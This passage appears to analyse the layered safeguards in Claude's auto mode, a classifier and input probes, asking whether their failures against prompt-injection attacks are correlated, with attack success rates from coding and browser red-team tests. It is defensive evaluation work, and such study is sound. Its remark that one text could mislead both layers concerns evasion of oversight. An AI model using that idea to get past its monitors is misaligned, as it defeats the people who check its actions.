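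Claude's auto mode combines the classifier discussed earlier with probes that inspect the model's inputs. An attack has to get past both layers, and their different positions should help. Anthropic describes the layers as failing independently, but their failures may be correlated, since the same text could mislead the probes and also make a harmful action look legitimate to the classifier.

The coding tests give limited evidence on whether a related pair of layers, the model's own resistance and the probes, fail independently. If they do, the probes should stop a similar share of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, whichever model they protect. The probes reduced the success rate by about 70 percent for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with extended thinking, but only from 0.45 to 0.41 percent for Mythos 5. The Mythos 5 rates are based on only about 36 successful attempts without probes and 33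 with them, and the probes may differ between models, so the results only weakly suggest that the layers' failures are related.

Testing the layers together avoids assumptions about how their failures are related. In Anthropic's browser test, professional testers' attacks on Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios with no safeguards and in none with auto mode on. If the scenarios are a fair sample, the result with auto mode on is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with successful attacks in up to 2.3 percent of similar scenarios for an attacker of the same skill who makes ten attempts.
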